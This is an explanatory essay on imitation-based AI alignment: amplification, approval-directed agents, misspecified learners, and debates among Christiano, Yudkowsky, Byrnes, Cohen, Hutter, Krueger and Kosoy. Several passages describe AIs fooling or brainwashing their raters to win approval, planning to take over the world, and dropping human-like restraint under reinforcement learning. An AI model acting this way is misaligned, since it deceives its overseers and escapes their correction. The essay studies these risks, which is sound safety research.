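Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial tasks. In one, X was given a rule for rearranging 64 items and had to say where an item would end up after many rearrangements. To find its position after 12 rearrangements, the team asks X where it will be after six, then where an item in that position will be after six more. The other tasks were following chains of variable definitions, adding up values that matched a pattern, finding the shortest path through a network, and finding the root of a tree.

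X learned these tasks almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. But the correct answers would have been much harder to supply. Ordinary training used tens of millions of them, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to break up a question, depending on the task.

The experiments used a hand-written program instead of humans to break up the questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments therefore don't show whether people can divide up real problems this way. The experiments also didn't test the problem from *Against mimicry*. Ordinary training had shown that the network could learn all five tasks, so X never had to imitate a team whose answers it couldn't learn to produce.

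That problem becomes more likely as the team improves, which is one reason some researchers moved from imitation to approval. In amplification by imitation, as in the 2018 experiments, X learns to produce the answer the team would give. In amplification by approval, X proposes an answer and the team rates it. If the team would write an elegant proof that X can't produce, X can still get a good rating for a long and clumsy one.

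Christiano thought imitation would run into serious trouble once the team became more capable than the kind of model being trained. Copying the team as closely as possible would then give good results only with a sophisticated definition of "close". Ought, a nonprofit that studied amplification with human participants, also moved toward approval. William Saunders, who worked on amplification there, thought approval made human experiments easier, but leaned toward using imitation wherever possible. Another suggestion was for the team to simplify its answers until X could learn them, as a teacher does with a child. This is another case of meeting halfway, with the team in Hugh's place. Approval makes this unnecessary, but brings back the risk that X will learn to fool its raters.

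### How good does a copy have to be?

Taylor and colleagues had posed part of this difficulty as a research problem in 2016, called "robust human imitation". They asked whether anyone could define a measurable score that always rises as a system gets better at imitating a human. They also wanted a statistical guarantee that a system trained on a person's past answers would eventually become reliable at answering questions as that person would.

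One of their candidates was a second system that, like Eva, tries to distinguish the machine's answers from the person's. They warned that if this second system could judge grammar but not content, the machine would learn only to write grammatical sentences. They also considered variational autoencoders, which learn to generate data similar to their training examples, but thought these could efficiently imitate people only on a restricted class of tasks.

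Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Taylor's co-authors, asked how much imperfection Christiano's plan could tolerate. He wrote *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* in March 2018, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it with Christiano's replies on 19 May. Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about exact imitation, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. Reinforcement learning offers no such assurance, because a developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also manipulate the computer's memory to send out hidden phone signals.

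Yudkowsky asked how fast this advantage disappears as the copy gets worse, and argued that the answer depends on how the copy is worse. A system exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent would probably still be safe. But one that only seemed human to a human judge could differ in any way the judge couldn't detect, and many of those differences could be lethal. This is a more dangerous version of the problem with the blocks, because two copies can be equally hard to tell from the original yet differ greatly in what they might do.

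He also argued that imitating someone exactly usually takes more ability than outperforming them. For example, beating the 19th-century Go master Shusaku is easier than playing so much like him that scholars can't tell the difference. An AI that could copy a person exactly would therefore already be extremely powerful, and developers would need some other way to make it safe before they could use it for imitation.

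Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation, but said his approach didn't require it. He planned to have a smarter overseer examine the AI's reasoning for signs that it had chosen an action for a harmful purpose. He also wanted techniques for finding the situations in which the AI was most likely to behave badly. An imperfect copy might then "mess up all over the place" without becoming dangerous. Christiano considered both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed".

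This answers Yudkowsky's objection to imperfect copies only if the oversight works. It is also far from Christiano's earlier copycat, which was supposed to be safe because of the imitation itself.

Yudkowsky had a separate objection to amplification. He doubted that many assistants, each working for no more than a day, could do advanced mathematics together unless they followed a procedure that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then have no influence on what the whole system did. Christiano replied that they could settle this by running experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

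### Approval without amplification

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a human brain, shares Yudkowsky's doubts about amplification but wants to keep approval-directed agents. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (18 March 2026), he argues that iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) would never produce an AI powerful enough to matter much for the risks from superintelligence. "Act-based" is Christiano's term for a group of designs that includes approval-directed agents and imitators. In a post copied on Arbital, Christiano says these designs all focus on users' short-term preferences about what to do.

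Byrnes draws on a 2018 analysis by Abram Demski. An AI that tries to get a human to rate it highly later has a reason to deceive or brainwash that human. An AI that evaluates its plans by what the human thinks of them now has no such reason, because the human would disapprove of being brainwashed.

He compares this with pride. Suppose Alex takes pride in being honest because he admires someone who values honesty. Alex wants that person's approval, but he wouldn't want to lie to get it, because he can imagine how the person would react to the lie. Byrnes thinks the brain rewards people for living up to this kind of imagined approval, and that a brain-like AI might work similarly.

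The comparison shows that an intelligent mind can care about approval without trying to get it by deception, at least some of the time, but Byrnes says he has no plan for building such a mind. He identifies two unsolved problems. First, a human can't inspect the millions of plans that an AI considers, so the AI needs a learned model of the human's judgment, which may be wrong. Second, even an accurate model can't evaluate an idea that the human wouldn't understand, such as a new concept in nanotechnology. Christiano accepted the same limit in *Approval directed agents*, where Arthur's decisions can be no better than Hugh's ability to judge them. Christiano's answer was to give Hugh better and better assistants, and Byrnes hasn't yet found a replacement for it.

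## What later research says about learners that cannot match their teacher

Theorists have since studied learners that, like Christiano's imaginary block-stacking robot, cannot match their teacher's behavior. They call this condition misspecification. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that much of the earlier theory assumed a learner with enough data and computing power could copy its teacher in every situation. Real machines often can't. A driverless car may be unable to recognize the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at a junction. Even two robots of the same make differ slightly because of wear and manufacturing faults, so a user who demonstrates by remote control, as Christiano imagined, may be operating a different body from the one that learns.

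### Errors that grow with length

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and standard training raises the probability they give to each token the teacher wrote. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, asked what happens when a model trained this way cannot match its teacher on texts of H tokens. They measure the gap between two distributions over whole texts, P and Q, by the squared Hellinger distance:

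D²(P, Q) = sum over all texts x of (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

This is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no text in common. If someone scores the texts from 0 to 1, by any standard at all, the learner's average score falls short of the teacher's by at most D. Rohatgi and colleagues look for guarantees of this form:

D²(learner, teacher) ≤ C × D²(best available model, teacher) + sampling error

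The sampling error shrinks as the learner sees more text. If one of the available models matches the teacher exactly, only sampling error remains, and the length of the texts makes no difference. If none does, the error also depends on C, which can grow in proportion to H with standard training. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C is at most about H × log W / δ, where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The proof assumes a finite set of models, independent samples of the teacher's text, and a limit W on how many times more probable any token can be under the teacher than under any of the models.

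An invented example shows how long outputs can lead training to select the worse model. Suppose training can select only one of two models. In 999 requests out of 1,000, the user asks a question with a one-token answer, which the teacher always gets right. The other request is for a program of H tokens, which the teacher always writes the same way. Model A answers every question correctly but gives each token of the program a probability of only 1/100. Model B writes the program perfectly but gives the right answer to a question only 10% of the time. Averaged over all requests, A's loss is 0.001 × H × ln 100, or about 0.0046 × H, and B's is 0.999 × ln 10, or about 2.3. If the program is shorter than about 500 tokens, training selects A. If it is longer, training selects B, which gets about 90% of requests wrong, even though A would fail on only one in 1,000.

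Better training formulas help, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that scores models token by token, C is at least proportional to H in some cases. Their example is extreme, because its best model is at a squared distance of only 2 to the power −H from the teacher, and even H times that is tiny. They also describe a method that compares models on whole texts and keeps C constant, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

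These results concern training that misses the best available imitation, whereas Christiano objected that the best available imitation can itself be bad. By the Hellinger measure, the robot that always drops the blocks is closer to its user (squared distance 1.55) than the robot that usually succeeds, but slowly (1.90). A perfect method, with C equal to 1 and unlimited data, would therefore select the robot that always fails.

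Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compare learner and teacher by reward instead. The learner isn't given the true reward, so it looks for the behaviour with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the teacher across a list of possible rewards. If the list contains only a reward for a standing pile, the method picks slow stacking. If it also contains a reward for stacking quickly, both robots fall 0.95 short in the worst case, so the method ranks them equally. As with the similarity measures, the result depends on the developer's choice of list.

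Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' main practical advice is about where the learner should start practising. To save time, developers often start it from situations in the teacher's demonstrations. But a robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point may be unable to get there by itself, in which case practising from there is wasted. The researchers prove that it helps to also start the learner from situations it can reach by itself, and their experiments on simulated movement tasks support this. Developers can find such situations in recordings of robots doing the task imperfectly.

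### Small students and strong teachers

Something like Christiano's problem also appears when developers train a small language model on the output of a stronger one. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten models, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on written solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison used solutions either from a model that reasons at length and reconsiders its steps or from a model of the same size that reasons briefly. Another used solutions from either a 72-billion-parameter teacher or a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives the average scores, in percent, of five of the students on five mathematics tests.

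| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with 7 billion parameters or more scored higher after training on long reasoning than on shorter reasoning, and all the smaller students scored lower. The teacher's size had a weaker effect, and only students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer did better with the small teacher. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much. One of the five tests, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises a student's average by 0.7 points.

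Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student on a mix of one part long solutions to four parts short ones. It scored 45.9, higher than when trained on either kind alone. This remedy resembles Christiano's "meeting halfway" scheme, in which the human demonstrates a method the machine can copy.

Unlike the block-stacking robot, none of these students learned to fail on purpose. One reason is that the researchers used rejection sampling, which removes the teacher's wrong solutions before the student sees them. The robot's user leaves the collapsed piles in the demonstrations, and those are the only part the robot can copy. The small students could also copy much of what their teachers did, so even a poor imitation solved some problems.

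What a weak student learns also depends on the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. Li and colleagues trained on text the teacher had written, which minimizes KL(teacher, student). In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities are used to score it, which usually minimizes KL(student, teacher). Suppose a teacher solves 70% of problems by a clever method and 30% by a plodding one. The student can carry out the plodding method perfectly, but when it tries the clever one, 90% of the time it makes a mistake that the teacher makes once in a thousand tries. Minimizing KL(teacher, student) makes the student try the clever method 70% of the time, so it solves only 37% of the problems. Minimizing KL(student, teacher) makes it try the clever method less than 1% of the time, so it solves 99%.

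The second order works well here because the teacher sometimes uses a method the student can manage. If giving up were the only behavior the teacher and student shared, the second order would train the student to give up.

### A reward on top of imitation

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all current cutting-edge models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a base model, which only predicts text. In its simplest form, training maximizes

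average reward − β × KL(model, base model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is partly the fallback Christiano expected, since the model now maximizes something, and when the reward comes from human ratings it resembles his approval-directed agent. But developers have kept imitation as a restraint on the maximizing, and the paper's title is almost word for word what made the copycat attractive.

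A robot trained this way could learn to stack the blocks slowly. If its base model gives slow success a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty for always succeeding slowly is β × ln 1,000, or about 6.9β, and a large enough reward outweighs that. But the penalty would be the same for anything else with a probability of one in a thousand, including things the user would never do. A predictor that is unsure about a person has to give such things some probability. Cohen and colleagues show that the penalty no longer reliably restrains the learner when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person, meaning one that weighs many hypotheses about how that person behaves.

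### Whether a poor imitator is still safe

Cohen and Hutter don't extend their defence of imitation to models like these. They write that reinforcement learning makes an agent as competent as possible, while imitation makes it as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents and be less strict with imitators.

Their positive argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to distinguish from one. An online critic objected that nobody has ever had the opportunity, so there is no record of what people would do with that much power. The critic still thought imitation was probably safe, because it was unlikely to give an AI such power.

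The argument is weaker for a learner that cannot match humans, because if a robot's user never stacks slowly or knocks over a bystander, standard training penalizes the robot equally for doing either. But this training doesn't favour the harmful departure from the user's behaviour, and taking over the world would require a long series of departures that all served the same purpose. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether training an imitator could produce something inside it with a purpose of its own.

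Most of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter reject are of this kind. Christiano's, which they call the "Cartesian Demon Argument", comes from his post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* It describes an AI that considers many possible worlds that could explain its data. Some of these contain intelligent beings who broadcast exactly this data so that the AI will take them seriously, then insert well-timed "mistakes" that give them influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the AI would prefer a simpler explanation that produces the same data without the beings. Christiano himself thought the argument was only possibly correct. It concerns an AI that predicts extremely well, so even a complete refutation would not bear on the robot and its blocks.

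### Learning to plan too well

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, addressed imperfect copies more directly in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). He argued that a system that learns to imitate people's decisions should learn something like the planning behind them, but probably not exactly the same process, and that a slightly different planner might be dangerous. In his example, a human plans only a limited time ahead, and the AI infers a version without the limit. Krueger allowed that such mistakes might be harmless and said he was very unsure how much the problem mattered.

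Cohen first took Krueger to mean human-like planning for a slightly wrong goal, which didn't seem catastrophic to Cohen. Krueger explained that he was worried about superhuman planning, because a planner without human limitations is probably simpler to describe. Cohen answered that the data would rule this out at once, because a powerful planner with almost any goal would try to take over the world, and the humans in the data don't.

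Krueger called this a very good argument but thought a neural network might first discover planning in general and only later learn the human restrictions, which would leave a dangerous period in between. In their 2025 paper, Cohen and Hutter add that an advanced learner would correct such a mistake if a small change explained the data better.

Cohen's argument is stronger than Krueger's for a learner that can represent human planning accurately. A system that only fits recorded data takes no actions during Krueger's dangerous period, so the danger would come from stopping training too early. Krueger's worry is harder to dismiss when the learner is misspecified, because a network too small to represent all the human restrictions might never get past that period. But the network would still need to be capable enough to plan dangerously, and nobody in the exchange showed that a network could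 be both that small and that capable.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thinks the danger may increase as networks grow. Bayesian learning usually arrives at an exact imitation only if the process being imitated is among the learner's hypotheses, a condition called realizability. When Kosoy wrote, networks were too small to contain a human brain. She expected larger ones to reach an intermediate state she called "pseudorealizability", in which a brain is among the hypotheses but is so complicated that it starts with a very low probability. A simpler hypothesis might be an agent that works out how humans behave from wider knowledge, such as how they evolved. The learner could then favour an agent that imitates humans for its own reasons.

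In the same discussion, Christiano distinguished between a system that plans because it imitates people who plan and one that plans in order to imitate. He thought existing language models looked much more like the first kind, and he counted each stronger model of that kind as weak evidence that any change would come late. Kosoy agreed that the models of the time had probably not reached the transition, but she couldn't name a concrete milestone for it, which makes her prediction hard to test.

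### The price of accuracy

In 2019, Wei Dai, a longtime participant in debates about AI alignment, suggested to Cohen that an accurate enough imitator might be safe but still arrive too late to help. A safe imitation of a human has to reproduce that person's values and many quirks irrelevant to the task, because nobody knows which parts of a mind can safely be left out. A dangerous AI can model people roughly and concentrate on whatever its goal requires. Dai therefore expected developers to need less data and computing power to build the dangerous AI.

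Cohen accepted this for tasks like chess, where an AI doesn't need to model people. He thought taking over the world was different, because the AI would have to predict how people would reason and respond, which would also be the hard part for an imitator. He also thought a moderate error about human values would be tolerable, because only an extreme error would amount to complete indifference to human life.

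Language models have given each of them some support. Written text gave developers a vast supply of human behaviour to imitate, so imitation came early and easily, which one would not have expected from Dai's argument. But developers then added reinforcement learning, and an accurate imitator trained without it has to compete with the models trained with it.

### Copying how people learn

In 2025 Steven Byrnes raised a different limit on imitation in an exchange with the AI researcher Cole Wyeth, who had proposed a scheme for safely making a person more capable. One step trains an AI to imitate the person, and Wyeth relied on the argument that pure imitation is probably safe. Byrnes thought an imitator could capture what someone knows at one moment, but not how they come to understand a new subject over weeks and months. Replacing the person with the imitator would then be a "giant and unrecoverable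 step backwards in capabilities".

Byrnes proposed a test with AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Developers would train it from scratch to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, then train an ordinary neural network on the complete record of its improvement. The test is whether that network, with its weights now fixed, could continue the improvement to 3500. Wyeth agreed that it couldn't with current methods, but he expected that a future imitation learner could if it was also allowed to play about as many games as AlphaZero.

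Developers could instead add a separate method for learning from experience. Byrnes answered that this would restore the AI's ability to learn, but the safety argument would no longer apply because the AI would not be a pure imitator. In his example, an AI learns Pac-Man from people who are nice to the ghosts, then keeps learning with the score as its reward and soon stops being nice to them. Wyeth replied that he wanted a system trained only by imitation, which would keep learning because the humans it copied kept learning. He saw no reason in principle why this was impossible.

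Byrnes extended the argument in 2026 and returned to misspecification. He said that a language model with fixed weights cannot come close to representing the process by which a person learns, however much text is in its context. He imagined training such a model without any linear algebra, then giving it several textbooks on the subject, and predicted that it would fail at hard questions that went beyond them. One critic replied that the model could write explanations for itself and build on them, as it already does when it reasons at length. Byrnes said these notes would help it no more than the textbooks, because its weights would be the same each time it read them. He acknowledged that nobody has run the experiment.
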